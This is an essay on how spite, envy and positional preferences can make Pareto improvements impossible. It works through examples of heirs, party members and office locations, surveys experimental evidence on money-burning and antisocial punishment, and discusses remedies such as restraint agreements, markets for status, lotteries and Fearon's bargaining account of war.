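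The equations give absurd results when each person's utility depends too strongly on the other's. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, repeat an example from David Pearce in which two people each add twice the other's utility to their own consumption. In the only solution, both are happier when either consumes *less*. Hatred gives a similarly absurd result. If Ana and Ben each subtract twice the other's utility from their own welfare, Ana's utility is one third of (2 × Ben's welfare − her own), so she gains when he prospers.

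For two people with fixed weights, the echoes die out only if the product of the weights is below 1. Solving the equations then gives the same formulas as for Ana and Ben, multiplied by a positive number, with *ab* below 1. So if each resents the other's overall satisfaction and their utilities are well defined, some joint rise in welfare would please both. A complete deadlock requires them to resent something narrower, such as the other's income, health or comfort. That seems plausible, since Ray and Vohra remark that people may envy others' economic position rather than the satisfaction they get from it.

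Ray and Vohra's main theorem covers games in which each player's utility depends only on their own action and the other players' utilities, and in which feedback between those utilities doesn't grow without limit. They prove that every equilibrium of such a game, where no player can gain by changing only their own action, is Pareto-optimal, whether the players love or hate one another. In the simplest case, Ana's actions affect Ben only through how satisfied she is, and his affect her in the same way, so each does best by looking after their own welfare. Once both have done so, no change can make both better off. The theorem doesn't apply to games where one player's action harms another directly, as happens in most quarrels, and Ray and Vohra don't claim that the games it covers are common.

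### Small grudges in large groups

With more people, much weaker feelings are enough for a deadlock. Two people with coefficients of 0.5, who each subtract half of the other's welfare from their own, could agree on many changes. But if a third party member, Carla, has the same attitude, each of the three subtracts half of each rival's welfare. If all three then gain 10, each gets 10 − 5 − 5 = 0. The three utilities always add up to zero, because each person's welfare counts once in their own utility and minus one half in each of the other two.

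If each of *n* people has a utility equal to their own welfare minus *c* times the total welfare of the others, the utilities add up to (1 − *c*(*n* − 1)) times total welfare. A general rise in welfare can therefore raise everyone's utility only if *c* is less than 1/(*n* − 1). In a village of 101 people, that limit is 0.01, so even mild resentment of each neighbour's welfare can rule out such shared gains.

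A common kind of preference falls exactly on this line. If a villager with 100 neighbours cares only about how far her income exceeds their average, she subtracts a hundredth of each neighbour's income from her own. A village full of such people can't agree on any change in incomes, not even one that doubles them all. *Negatively interdependent preferences* (Ok and Koçkesen, 2000) presents a theory that leaves more room for agreement. Its basic postulate is that individuals want a better position than their peers, but their well-being also depends on material consumption. If each villager subtracts only half the average, doubling everyone's income from 100 to 200 raises each villager's result from 50 to 100, so they all agree to it.

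### Strictly competitive games

Ana and Ben's deadlock at *ab* = 1 is an example of what game theorists call a *strictly competitive* game, a two-player game in which any change that makes one player better off makes the other worse off. The definition covers *mixed strategies*, in which a player picks an action at random with chosen probabilities, so the players must also have opposite preferences over every gamble their choices can produce.

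The part about gambles matters because people with opposed preferences over sure outcomes can still both gain from a lottery. Suppose Ruth and Daniel's only sure options are again Ruth alone, Daniel alone and alternate years, but both would find alternating tiresome, so it is worth only 40 to her and 30 to him. They rank these three options in opposite orders. But if alternating is the default, both would rather toss a coin for the house.

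For the heirs to be opposed about lotteries too, the numbers would have to be different. Alternate years is worth 40 to Ruth, so she finds it exactly as good as a 40% chance of getting the house. Daniel would have to be indifferent between the two as well. If he preferred one, a slight change in the odds would produce a gamble that both heirs preferred to alternate years, or one that both liked less. A lottery that gives Ruth a 40% chance of the house gives Daniel a 60% chance, so alternate years would have to be worth 60 to him. Their values would then add up to 100, as they do for the other two options.

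This reasoning assumes that the heirs can agree on any lottery they like. Players in a game usually randomise separately, so they can't produce some lotteries. If two players each toss their own coin to choose between two actions, all four combinations can come up, so they can't limit the gamble to two opposite corners of the table. The game theorist Robert Aumann claimed in 1987 that strictly competitive games are nevertheless zero-sum once each player's utility is suitably scaled. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, found no proof of this in the literature and supplied two.

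In rough outline, one of the proofs starts by putting the first player's gains and the second player's losses on scales from 0 to 1. The outcome with the first player's largest gain must also have the second player's largest loss, since otherwise both could do better by moving from some outcome to another. The same holds for the smallest gain and loss. If gain and loss differ anywhere, there is an outcome where they differ most, and the players can mix their strategies to produce a gamble worth exactly as much to the first player as that outcome. Strict competition makes the second player indifferent too, so gain and loss differ by the same amount in the gamble. But the difference in a gamble is an average of the differences in its possible results. One of those results is the first player's best outcome, where the difference is zero, so the average must be smaller than the largest difference.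 This contradiction shows that gain and loss are equal everywhere.

The rescaling multiplies a player's utilities by a positive number and adds a constant. If three outcomes are worth 100, 40 and 0 to Ruth, and 5, 17 and 25 to Daniel, the sums are 105, 57 and 25. Multiplying Daniel's numbers by 5 makes every sum 125, and subtracting 125 from each of his new numbers makes every sum zero. In a graph with one player's utility on each axis, the outcomes of such a game lie on a line that slopes downwards. The forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* argues that this line is what remains of "zero-sum" after any change of units.

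Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extended the theorem from games with a finite number of actions to a much wider class, including games with a continuous range of actions. They also warn that a game in which the players disagree about every sure outcome will generally stop being strictly competitive once the players can mix, as in the case of alternate years.

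Lotteries are no use in a strictly competitive game because the payoffs lie on a straight line. The value of a lottery is the average of the values of its results, and an average of points on a line is another point on that line. A coin toss can therefore move Ruth and Daniel along the line, but it can't make them both better off.

### Three people who care only about rank

The theorem about strictly competitive games covers two players. For larger groups, the simplest case of pure opposition is a ranking. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla care only about their rank in the party, and each prefers first to second and second to third. Without ties, there are six possible rankings.

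All six rankings are Pareto-optimal. The three people's places always add up to 6, so one person can move up only if another moves down and is worse off. This holds even if they differ in how strongly they want rank or how they feel about second place, and it holds for a hundred people as well as for three.

Lotteries don't change this. If Ana is first, Ben second and Carla third, Ana will accept only a lottery that keeps her first for certain. Since first place is then taken, Ben will accept only one that keeps him second for certain, which leaves Carla third. A strict consensus scheme would therefore preserve any existing ranking, whether it came about by merit, inheritance or conquest.

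The result is different if the baseline is a lottery. Suppose first place is worth 100 to everyone and third place 0, while second place is worth 80 to Ana and 20 to each of the others. If the party draws all three places at random, Ana's expected utility is (100 + 80 + 0)/3 = 60, and the others get 40 each. All three do better if Ana takes second place and Ben and Carla toss a coin for first. Ana then gets 80, and the others get an expected 50 each. With only two people, there is no middle place for them to value differently, so a contest for rank between them is strictly competitive.

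If the three want only to rank equally, they can all tie for first place. The deadlock also assumes a single ranking, so it ignores the possibility that they could trade status in one ranking for status in another.

### Ideal points on a map

Many disagreements are about where to settle rather than who comes first. Suppose the party needs a new office, and each member wants it as close to home as possible. On a grid of the town marked in kilometres, Ana lives at (0, 0) and Ben at (8, 0). Economists and political scientists call these locations their *ideal points*. The axes could instead represent two policies, such as the tax rate and the retirement age.

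If only Ana and Ben have a say and the office is at (4, 3), it is 5 km from each of them. Moving it to (4, 0) reduces both distances to 4 km. Whenever the office is off the straight line between their homes, it can be moved closer to both. Once it is on that line, any move that brings it closer to one of them takes it further from the other.

Then Carla joins, who lives at (4, 8). The old office at (4, 3) is also 5 km from her. Moving it to (4, 0) would make her journey 8 km, so she refuses. No other move suits all three either. Moving the office a kilometre north helps Carla but puts it 5.7 km from the other two. Moving it a kilometre east helps Ben but hurts Ana and Carla.

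In general, the Pareto-optimal places form the *convex hull* of the ideal points, which is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins at those points. For two people it is the line segment between their homes, and for three it is the whole triangle with their homes at the corners.

Both halves of the rule have short proofs. If the office is outside the shape, moving it straight to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every ideal point, because the whole shape lies on the far side of that point. If the office is inside the shape, its location is a weighted average of the ideal points, so they can't all lie ahead of it, whichever way it moves. At least one is behind it or directly to one side, and the office ends up further from that one.

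For two people on a plane, then, exact opposition is a knife-edge case. The line between two homes has no width, and an office that is slightly off it leaves room for both to gain. Put differently, Ana and Ben each have a direction in which they would most like the office to go, and they can find a compromise unless the two directions are exactly opposite. (The gain may be tiny. From a spot 100 metres off the line at (4, 0.1), moving to the line saves each of them about a metre.)

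With three people at the corners of a triangle, opposition is robust. The office at (4, 3) is more than 2 km from the nearest edge of the triangle, so we could move it by 2 km in any direction, or move everyone's home by a few hundred metres, and still no change would suit all three. They want to go three different ways, but none of them wants the exact opposite of what another wants, and nobody bears a grudge.

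Agreement gets easier with more issues and harder with more people. If the three also had to choose how many floors the office should have, the map would have a third dimension. A triangle is flat in three dimensions, so small changes could again end the opposition, and it would take a fourth person for the opposition to survive them. Lotteries don't help if everyone's disappointment grows in proportion to distance, because instead of tossing a coin between two sites, the members can choose the point halfway between them. That point is at least as close to each home as the two sites are on average.

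The simple shape depends on people minding a kilometre equally in every direction. If Ana hates going uphill and Ben doesn't, the best places for the two of them may form a curve, though still a thin one.

### What brings a shared gain back

All these deadlocks depend on people being opposed about everything under negotiation, so they end if Ruth wants one thing that Daniel doesn't mind her having. In the earlier example, the will settles the house by a free coin toss, and each heir can expect 50. Suppose the heirs can also decide what happens to their mother's piano, which would otherwise go to charity. It is worth 10 to Ruth, with or without the house, and Daniel doesn't care who gets it. Giving it to her raises what she can expect to 60 and leaves him at 50. As long as neither heir holds an unconditional refusal, they can also share the gain. If Ruth takes the piano and accepts a 45% chance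 of the house, each can expect 55.

The same method works in the other cases. Three party members who care mostly about rank and a little about pay will all accept a pay rise that keeps them in the same order. In the office case, payments may make agreement possible. Suppose a kilometre is worth 10 coins to Ana and to Ben but only 1 to Carla. Moving the office from (4, 3) to (4, 0) saves Ana and Ben 10 coins' worth of travel each and costs Carla 3. If they each pay her 2 coins, all three are better off.

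Spite can close off this route. If Daniel begrudges Ruth every improvement in her life, he minds her having the piano because she would enjoy it. In the formulas for Ana and Ben, each objects to anything that raises the other's welfare, so they have no equivalent of the piano. The route requires some area of life that the resentment doesn't affect. For example, a man who can't bear his sister being richer than him may still be glad when she recovers from an illness.

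In most of these cases, shared gains also return if the baseline is bad for everyone. If the party's current lease is for an office at (4, −3), outside the triangle, Ana, Ben and Carla will all vote to move the office to (4, 0).

Ruth and Daniel each gained 20 by tossing a coin instead of going to court, assuming that neither wished the other ill. If those gains are in welfare, and each heir's utility is their own welfare minus *a* times the other's, settling raises each heir's utility by 20 − 20*a*. When *a* is 0.5, they gain 10 each. When *a* is 1, they gain nothing, because each heir's relief at avoiding court is cancelled by annoyance that the other avoids it too. When *a* is 1.5, they each lose 10 by settling, so both prefer to go to court.

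## How common and how strong these preferences are

In the formulas for Ana and Ben, *a* is the most welfare Ana would give up to lower Ben's by one unit. Economists have tried to measure how much people will give up to make others worse off. Some ask people to choose between imaginary societies. Others give people money in a laboratory and let them spend it on making strangers poorer. Money isn't the same as welfare, so the results are only a rough guide to *a*, but they give some idea of how many people would give up anything at all, and whether ill will is usually strong enough to rule out shared gains.

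### Choosing between imaginary worlds

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published the best-known survey of positional preferences in 1998. According to Harvard Magazine, they put 12 questions to 257 staff, faculty members and students at the School of Public Health. Each question offered a choice between having twice as much of something as other people and having double that amount but less than everyone else. For income, the choice might be between earning 50,000 where others earn 25,000 and earning 100,000 where others earn 200,000. On the income question, 48% preferred the lower income that was higher than other people's.

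To estimate how strong a preference this takes, suppose a respondent's utility is her own income minus *a* times the average income of other people. The first world is then worth 50,000 − 25,000*a* to her and the second 100,000 − 200,000*a*, so she picks the first if *a* is more than about 0.29. A village where everyone's *a* was just above that would still welcome a change that doubled everyone's income, because the deadlock over incomes only begins when *a* reaches 1. The survey doesn't show how many of the 48% have an *a* that high. It may also overstate their *a*, because someone who thinks 50,000 is plenty would gain little from another 50,000, so even a weak wish to be ahead would lead her to pick the first world.

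The answers depended heavily on what the question was about. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes the 1998 survey's main findings, which were that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least positional. In Solnick and Hemenway's second survey, published in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional. Respondents also cared more about how they compared with others on good things, such as restaurant meals, than on bad ones, such as potholes and unpleasant dental work. These differences leave room for shared gains. If Ana resents Ben's salary but not his holidays or his health, longer holidays and better hospitals can do for them what the piano did for Ruth and Daniel.

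These surveys are hard to rely on for several reasons. The choices were hypothetical, so respondents had nothing at stake. The first sample came from a single school at one university. The findings on group differences are also inconsistent. *Mea Culpa* also quotes a study in which women cared more than men about relative income, whereas the 2005 survey found no significant effect of gender, age or income. Finally, a respondent who prefers the first world may want to be ahead only as a means to something else.

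Some economists reject this conclusion. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* uses extensive new survey results and evidence about people's actual choices to conclude that people care about real income and not relative income. That seems too strong as a claim about everybody, since nearly half of the Harvard respondents chose higher relative income over higher real income. But many migrants accept a lower rank in a richer country, which is some evidence that the hypothetical choice exaggerates what people would give up for rank.

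### Paying more because others can't have it

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested whether people value a good more when others cannot get it. In the simplest experiments, buyers would pay more for a good when more people were explicitly barred from acquiring it. In auctions, the experimenters excluded some people at random, and the remaining bidders raised their bids substantially. Standard auction theory does not explain this, since a bidder with fewer rivals can win with the same bid or a lower one. Because the exclusion was random, bidders also could not infer anything from it about the good's quality.

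The effect was large enough that a seller could expect more revenue from excluding people than from admitting extra bidders. Imas and Madarász use the same motive to explain why some people oppose redistribution and why groups discriminate against one another.

This is the most direct evidence that part of the value of owning something can come from other people's lack of it. It isn't evidence of a full exclusive-control preference, though. The buyers put a higher price on the good, but nothing in the result suggests that they would have refused to let a barred person in if somebody had paid them enough. A gentler explanation is also possible, that people who keep a chance others have lost feel lucky and don't want to waste it.

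### Paying to make strangers poorer

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports a 1998 experiment at Warwick University, in which 116 people, mostly students, played in anonymous groups of four. The players first built up winnings by betting on random draws. The two players in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet got larger stakes and a gift of extra money, and everyone could see this on their screens. Each player could then pay between 2 and 25 pence per pound to destroy ("burn") the others' money. Nobody could gain money by burning.

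Even so, 62.5% of the players burned something, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this, because the share of burners was still 62.3% when Zizzo and Oswald left out the ten people who seemed not to have followed the instructions.

Players kept burning even at a price of 25 pence, which the researchers had expected to stop them. The share of players who burned was unrelated to the price, but the average amount burned fell from about £5.64 at the lower prices to about £3.15 at the highest.

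If we treat money as welfare, a player who pays 25 pence to destroy a stranger's pound has an *a* of at least 0.25 towards that stranger. Two people with exactly that much ill will towards each other could still agree on any improvement in which neither gained more than four times as much as the other. In a group of five with the same ill will towards each other, no one would have a reason to agree to a change that benefited everyone equally.

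The burners mostly targeted the richest players, and the players who had received no gift burned gift money much more readily than money won by betting. Their *a* was apparently much lower towards someone who had been lucky at betting than towards someone who had received a gift. Many of the favoured players seem instead to have expected an attack and burned others' money first. One of them wrote "So I fried them first" on the questionnaire.

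Zizzo later ran a version in which only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect, so the others could not burn a player whose decision counted (*Fear the Evil Eye*). Almost half still burned, and they destroyed about 23% of the other players' earnings. So fear of being burned explains some of the original result, but probably not most of it.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove the sense of unfairness as well. In two sessions with 40 students at Tilburg University, they paid the students to evaluate magazine advertisements. Each student got one, two or three at random in each round, so anonymous partners could expect equal pay. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings, at no cost and for no gain.

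Students destroyed their partner's money in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see exactly what had happened. In another version, a random draw also wiped out part of the partner's earnings, so a student could pass off the destruction as bad luck. The rate was then 39.4%, and it showed no sign of falling over the rounds. Students with little work, who could expect to be poorer than their partners, destroyed no more than the others, which counts against envy as the motive.

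Because the destruction was free, the experiment shows only that some people's *a* is above zero. The destruction was also small, and the same pairs played together for eight or ten rounds. A later experiment avoids some of these limits. Jeon and Mago (2026), reviewing the field in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, report that Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann ran a single-round version in which destroying money cost a fifth of the damage. About 26% of participants destroyed money when they could hide it and 10% when they couldn't. Since nobody could retaliate after a single round, the difference probably comes from shame. Low figures are therefore hard to interpret, because some people who leave a stranger's money alone may do so only to avoid looking spiteful.

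Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies of this general kind, with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. People reduced someone else's earnings in about 29% of the decisions where they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum possible amount. The rate of such decisions varied widely between games. It was about 60% in vendetta games, where two players take turns at costly theft from each other, and 14% in cooperation games where players could answer one punishment with another. The 29% is a share of decisions, not of people, so it doesn't mean that 29% of people are spiteful.

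Karakostas and colleagues found no sign that published studies report more destruction than unpublished ones, as they might if journals favoured such unwelcome results. If anything, published studies report less. People also destroyed more in field experiments than in laboratory ones, so the laboratory does not seem to make people unusually nasty.

### Fear, boredom and unfairness

A cleaner test of spite gives only one player the power to destroy, so that player has no attack to fear. Abbink and Thomas de Haan did this in their first-strike game, where a player could pay to disable a partner, who then lost all earnings so far and couldn't hit back. When both players had this power, the destruction rate was 77.8%. When only one had it, nobody used it. In a simpler version by another team, about half of the players struck when both could, and 4% did when only one could. When that team also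 offered a shield, most of the players who would have attacked took the shield instead, because they wanted safety.

Fear works differently in Abbink and Sadrieh's game, because both students choose simultaneously and destroying a partner's money doesn't protect one's own. Someone who destroys because he expects the same treatment is taking revenge for something that may never happen. This seems to be common. In the single-round version, 56% of those who destroyed money in secret expected their partner to do it too. This is a kind of ill will, but it depends on expecting harm, so people might lose it if they learned that their partners were harmless.

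Other one-sided experiments did find some destruction. Jeon and Mago report a rate of 15.5% in one and about 11% in another, an online study of more than 400 Americans in which destroying money cost the participants nothing. The largest study they describe, by Michal Bauer and colleagues, tested more than 10,000 people, including nationally representative samples of adults. About 4% destroyed a stranger's money when they decided alone, and about 13% did when they decided as part of a group, where nobody could attribute the choice to them. For people acting alone, calmly and without a grievance, 4% is probably the best single estimate, though results range from zero to 15.5%.

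Boredom may account for some of the destruction. Participants who can do nothing in the game except destroy money may do it just to have something to do. In one experiment, giving people another activity alongside the game significantly reduced the destruction, and describing the money as the group's common property brought it close to zero. Abbink and Sadrieh used the advertisements partly to prevent boredom and partly to disguise what the experiment was about, in case students destroyed money because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Boredom can't easily explain why the students destroyed so much more when they could hide it.

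Experimenters could also influence people in the opposite direction. In a study of 480 people in rural Namibia, 15.8% destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter their decision in person, compared with 29.8% when only the other participants couldn't find out what they had decided. This suggests that participants expect disapproval rather than approval. But when even the experimenter couldn't tell who had done what, the rate was 19.4%, and fear of disapproval alone would predict a higher rate.

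Unfairness is a better-supported explanation. In data assembled by Karakostas and colleagues, people chose to destroy about 9 percentage points less often when everyone had earned or received their money by a fair procedure. In an experiment by Kerstin Grosch and Holger Rau, a discriminatory rule left some workers unpaid regardless of their performance. These workers destroyed more of their paid colleagues' money than unpaid workers did under fairer rules, even though the colleagues had no part in the decision. They may have cared more about having their protest heard than about making their colleagues poorer.

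A sense of unfairness is a good explanation for what Zizzo and Oswald's poorer players did, but a weak one for what the Tilburg students did. It doesn't explain what the winners did in another experiment, where people competed and could then destroy one another's money. Winners destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did. A winner has no reason to envy a loser, so either the competition had made the winners hostile or they feared what the losers would do.

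### Punishing people who cooperate

In a *public goods game*, each player decides how much of their money to put into a common pot that pays out to everyone. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns the most by keeping their own money. Players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Punishing freeloaders makes some sense because it may shame them into contributing, but punishing someone who contributed a lot tends to discourage the contributions that benefit everybody.

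Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran this game with 16 comparable groups around the world. In some places people punished only those who gave little, while in others they punished the generous just as much. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that punishing the generous was common among players from Saudi Arabia, Greece and Oman, and that the most generous players, from Boston, went home with more than 2.5 times as much money as the least generous, from Muscat. In some groups, antisocial punishment was strong enough to cancel the boost punishment otherwise gives cooperation.

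Much of this punishment looks like revenge, since the players who had been punished most heavily were the most likely to punish in this way. Herrmann and colleagues also found more of it where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. One group of participants can't represent a whole country, and 16 groups are few for comparing societies. Still, differences this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed share of humanity is spiteful. The share of people willing to harm a cooperative stranger seems to depend a great deal on what they have learned to expect from strangers.

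Hardly any of these experiments involve suffering, which is what a sadist wants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* describes one that comes closer, in which 71 people chose among unpleasant tasks. About 27% chose to kill bugs by grinding them up in a machine, about as many chose to help with the killing, and the rest preferred cleaning toilets or enduring pain. A hidden barrier kept the bugs from being killed. Those who chose to kill had the highest scores on a questionnaire about sadistic impulses, and the more sadistic among them reported more pleasure. So cruelty for enjoyment does occur among ordinary volunteers, but someone who would rather kill a bug than clean a toilet may not want any person to suffer.

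### Motives, abundance and the rarest people

Whether people hold these preferences for their own sake is the hardest thing to tell from their behavior. The one-sided experiments come closest, because they remove gain, fear and unequal pay as possible motives one after another, and a few people still destroy others' money. Some researchers think that even these people want to have an effect on others, good or bad, rather than the victim's loss itself. In a field experiment among herders in southern Namibia, 16% of those who destroyed money had also made above-average contributions to a common pot. Such people might be just as happy with a harmless way of affecting others.

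The same experiment offers limited evidence about abundance. The herders came from areas with similar culture and politics but differently productive land. In the less productive areas, 40% destroyed a partner's money, compared with 23% in the more productive ones. Among herders who didn't expect their partner to do the same, the figures were 22% and 7%. Abundance may therefore reduce spite without eliminating it, though even the more productive areas were far from abundant.

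There is less evidence on how reflection affects these preferences. Participants usually decide within minutes and never have to reconsider. Bauer and colleagues found that destruction fell markedly when groups had to discuss and justify their choice. The discussion may have changed people's minds, or people may just not have wanted to argue for destruction. Only the first explanation would bear on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish the two.

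For ordinary bargaining, the typical strength of ill will matters most, and the evidence on that is fairly reassuring. A person who would pay 25 pence to take a pound from a stranger can still make many deals with him. But when each person has a veto, the outcome depends on whoever is hardest to satisfy, and experiments are poorly suited to finding that person. Suppose that one person in a million wants a certain group to suffer and would accept no compensation for giving that up. That would be about 8,000 people in the world, but a study as large as Bauer's would have only about a 1% chance of including one of them.

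These experiments also could not identify a man who would give up everything he owned to ruin a stranger. The highest price Zizzo and Oswald charged was 25 pence for each pound destroyed, and at that price he would behave exactly like a student who finds it funny. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to keep raising the price of the harm, or keep offering more money to forgo it, until the student stopped, which none of these experiments did.

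## Ways to satisfy rival preferences together

Someone who would pay 25 pence to destroy a stranger's pound, but wouldn't pay 2 pounds, wants other things more than he wants the stranger to be poor. He may accept an arrangement that gives him enough of those other things, even if the stranger gains too. Most proposals for reconciling rival preferences rely on a similar trade-off. What they offer affects whether they help with a wish for rank, a wish that someone else fare badly, or a wish for sole control.

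### Spending less on the same contest

If everyone in Hirsch's crowd stopped standing on tiptoe, they would all be more comfortable and see just as well. Frank (2005) argues in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* that people waste a good deal of ordinary spending in the same way, through what he calls positional arms races.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each work longer hours to buy a bigger house. Each values the extra space at 3 and the lost free time at 5. Each also values having the bigger of the two houses at 4 and having the smaller at −4.

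| Who buys a bigger house | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ana | +2 | −4 |
| Only Ben | −4 | +2 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

Each of them does better by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy. Their houses are again the same size, but both end up at −2. An enforceable agreement not to buy would raise each of them to 0 without changing the ranking.

The race depends on Ana and Ben caring more about how their houses compare than about how their free time compares. If having more free time than the other were also worth 4, and having less were worth −4, then whoever bought alone would gain 4 on houses, lose 4 on free time and end up at −2, so neither would buy. Frank makes the same point about armies. A country that consumes less than its rival may feel some discomfort, but one that is less well armed may lose its independence, so both countries overspend on weapons.

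Frank's evidence includes the size of American houses. The median new house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict. Frank thinks the richest households built bigger and raised the standard for the people just below them, who did the same to the people below them. Other causes, such as easier credit, could have contributed. Frank doubts that envy is the main motive, since a family that doesn't keep up with local spending on housing may have to send its children to a worse school.

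He favours using taxes to enforce restraint, and compares them to charges on pollution. Kashdan and Klein, two critics of his policy proposals, question whether leisure and government activity are much less positional than the things he wants to tax. The example depends on leisure being less positional. If Ana and Ben compared free time as keenly as houses, there would be no race for a tax to stop.

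Mutual restraint also won't get unanimous support if some people expect to get ahead by competing. A family that plans to overtake its neighbours loses the chance to do so when everyone agrees to stop building. The agreement benefits people who would have spent the money and ended up with the same rank.

Restraint can also help when people want exclusive control of the same thing, because it reduces what they spend on the contest without deciding who wins. If Ruth and Daniel each dismiss their second lawyer, their chances in court may stay the same and the house will carry a smaller mortgage. Restraint can also help people who harm one another out of fear, like the players in the first-strike experiments who gave up attacking when they could buy a shield. It doesn't help two people who hate each other enough to accept a loss to see the other lose.

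### Buying and selling rank

Restraint leaves everyone's rank unchanged, but people can also trade rank if some want it more than others. Suppose Ana's work brings in 100 a day and Ben's brings in 60, and each could earn that much in a firm of equally productive people. If they work together, being the best in the office is worth 10 a day to Ana, and being the worst is as bad for Ben as losing 4 a day. A firm can pay Ana 93 and Ben 67, so that she in effect buys her rank from him for 7 a day. The firm still spends 160 in total, and each of them is 3 a day better off than among equals.

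Frank argues that workers trade wages for rank in real labour markets. Pay within firms is usually more equal than productivity, which he takes as a sign that productive workers accept lower wages for the pleasure of outranking their colleagues. Employers may have other reasons to even out pay, such as the difficulty of measuring what each person contributes, but the argument is sound in theory. *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure* shows by example that if workers care about relative income and can choose their coworkers, the resulting market for rank is a Pareto improvement on paying each worker exactly what they produce.

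This example counts against Drissen's claim that positional competition is necessarily win-lose. Only one person can be the best in the office, but Ben prefers the job with lower rank and higher pay. The trade works because he minds his rank less than Ana enjoys hers, and because he is free to leave. If he needed 12 in extra pay to accept being the worst, no wage could suit them both, and they would work for different firms.

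Frank has used the same reasoning to defend progressive taxation, as a payment from those with high rank in society to those with low rank. Friedman, in *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution*, raises three objections. First, people compare themselves mostly with those near them, and most recipients of redistribution are far from the taxpayers. Second, if ordinary voters gained from other people's poverty, they should have voted against programmes meant to end it, and American voters often haven't. Third, if everybody gains when others get poorer, the rich and the poor should each want to impoverish the other. The third objection overlooks that a weak wish to be ahead can coexist with sympathy that outweighs it, but the first is stronger. The two cases also differ in consent, since Ben can turn down a job, but few people can leave a society because they dislike their place in it.

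Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, consider a society where people buy status openly. Everyone has the same tastes, and the supply of high positions can't grow. A high position makes each unit of consumption more valuable, partly because it gives access to clubs and friends that others can't get.

In a simple example, Ana and Ben have 100 coins between them, and there are two positions, one high and one low. In the low position, a person's utility is the square root of their coins, so each extra coin adds less than the one before. In the high position, it is twice the square root.

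| Arrangement | Coins (high, low) | Utility (high, low) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the low position gets compensation | 20, 80 | 8.9, 8.9 | 8.9 |
| They draw lots for the positions and split the coins equally | 50, 50 | 14.1, 7.1 | 10.6 |
| They draw lots, and the winner also gets most of the coins | 80, 20 | 17.9, 4.5 | 11.2 |

Under the first arrangement the two are equally well off, and neither envies the other's combination of rank and money. But both would prefer the third, since an even chance of each result gives each of them an expected utility of 11.2. Coins add more utility for whoever has the high position, so the third arrangement gives that person most of them. A planner maximizing total utility would divide the coins the same way.

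The loser of that lottery ends up with half the utility that compensation would have provided, and would want to cancel the deal if he could. A consensus scheme can approve the lottery if it requires consent before the draw, but can't carry it out if it requires consent again afterwards.

A lottery can help even when someone already holds the high position. Suppose Ana holds it, Ben holds the low one, and each has 50 coins, so her utility is 14.1 and his is 7.1. They could hold a lottery in which the winner gets the high position and 80 coins, the loser gets the low position and 20, and Ana has a 75% chance of winning. Her expected utility would rise to 14.5 and Ben's to 7.8. If they cared only about rank, Ana would refuse, but here she accepts the risk because she may also gain money.

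Becker and colleagues show that a market for status doesn't need explicit prices. A society can rank people by how much they own of some otherwise useless good, such as gold or diamonds, with the same results. If the supply of the good is fixed, the money spent on it merely changes hands. If people can produce more of it, they use up labour and materials to end up in the same order, and everyone would be better off if they produced less. Frank's arms race over houses is an example, since builders can always put up bigger ones. A further problem arises when income itself decides rank, because someone who wins a gamble pushes other people down without paying them for it.

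Buying some kinds of standing may diminish them. If the whole party knows that Ben took money to step aside, its members may admire Ana less for becoming leader, and their admiration may have been what she wanted. Trade can sometimes help with the other preferences too. Ruth might buy Daniel's claim to the house, or pay him not to burn it down, though paying people not to do harm gives others a reason to threaten it. No trade is possible with someone whose refusal is unconditional.

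### Sharing what nobody can divide

People who want the same indivisible thing can draw lots for it, take turns, or let one of them keep it and pay the other. Which method works depends on what each person wants. Suppose Ruth and Daniel inherit a house. Taking turns is enough for Ruth if she wants to be alone in the house whenever she is there, but not if she can't bear Daniel ever living in it. A lottery gives one of them undivided control for good, but each risks getting nothing. A payment works if one of them would rather have the money.

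The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such deals should nearly always be available to governments, because war is costly. Suppose two countries claim the same border hill, which is worth 100 to each of them. The first would win a war with a probability of 60%, and fighting would cost each side 15. War is then worth 45 to the first country and 25 to the second. Both would do better by drawing lots, as long as the first country's chance of getting the hill is between 45% and 75%. The first could also take the hill and pay the second between 25 and 55. The range of deals that both prefer to war is as wide as their combined costs of fighting.

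Fearon gives two main reasons why governments still fight. First, each side has a motive to exaggerate its strength, so they may disagree about who would win. If the first country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and the second thinks its own chance is 60%, they expect 65 and 45 from a war, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Second, a side may not trust its rival to keep a promise, because whoever gets the hill can put guns on it and then demand the valley.

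Fearon gave less weight to indivisibility as a cause of war because governments could always pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. He thought that when governments treat something as indivisible, the reason usually lies in domestic politics or something similar, not in the thing itself. Antagonistic preferences are a more serious problem for his argument. He treated the enemy's losses as irrelevant, but a government that enjoys those losses will subtract them from its cost of war, which shrinks the range of possible deals.

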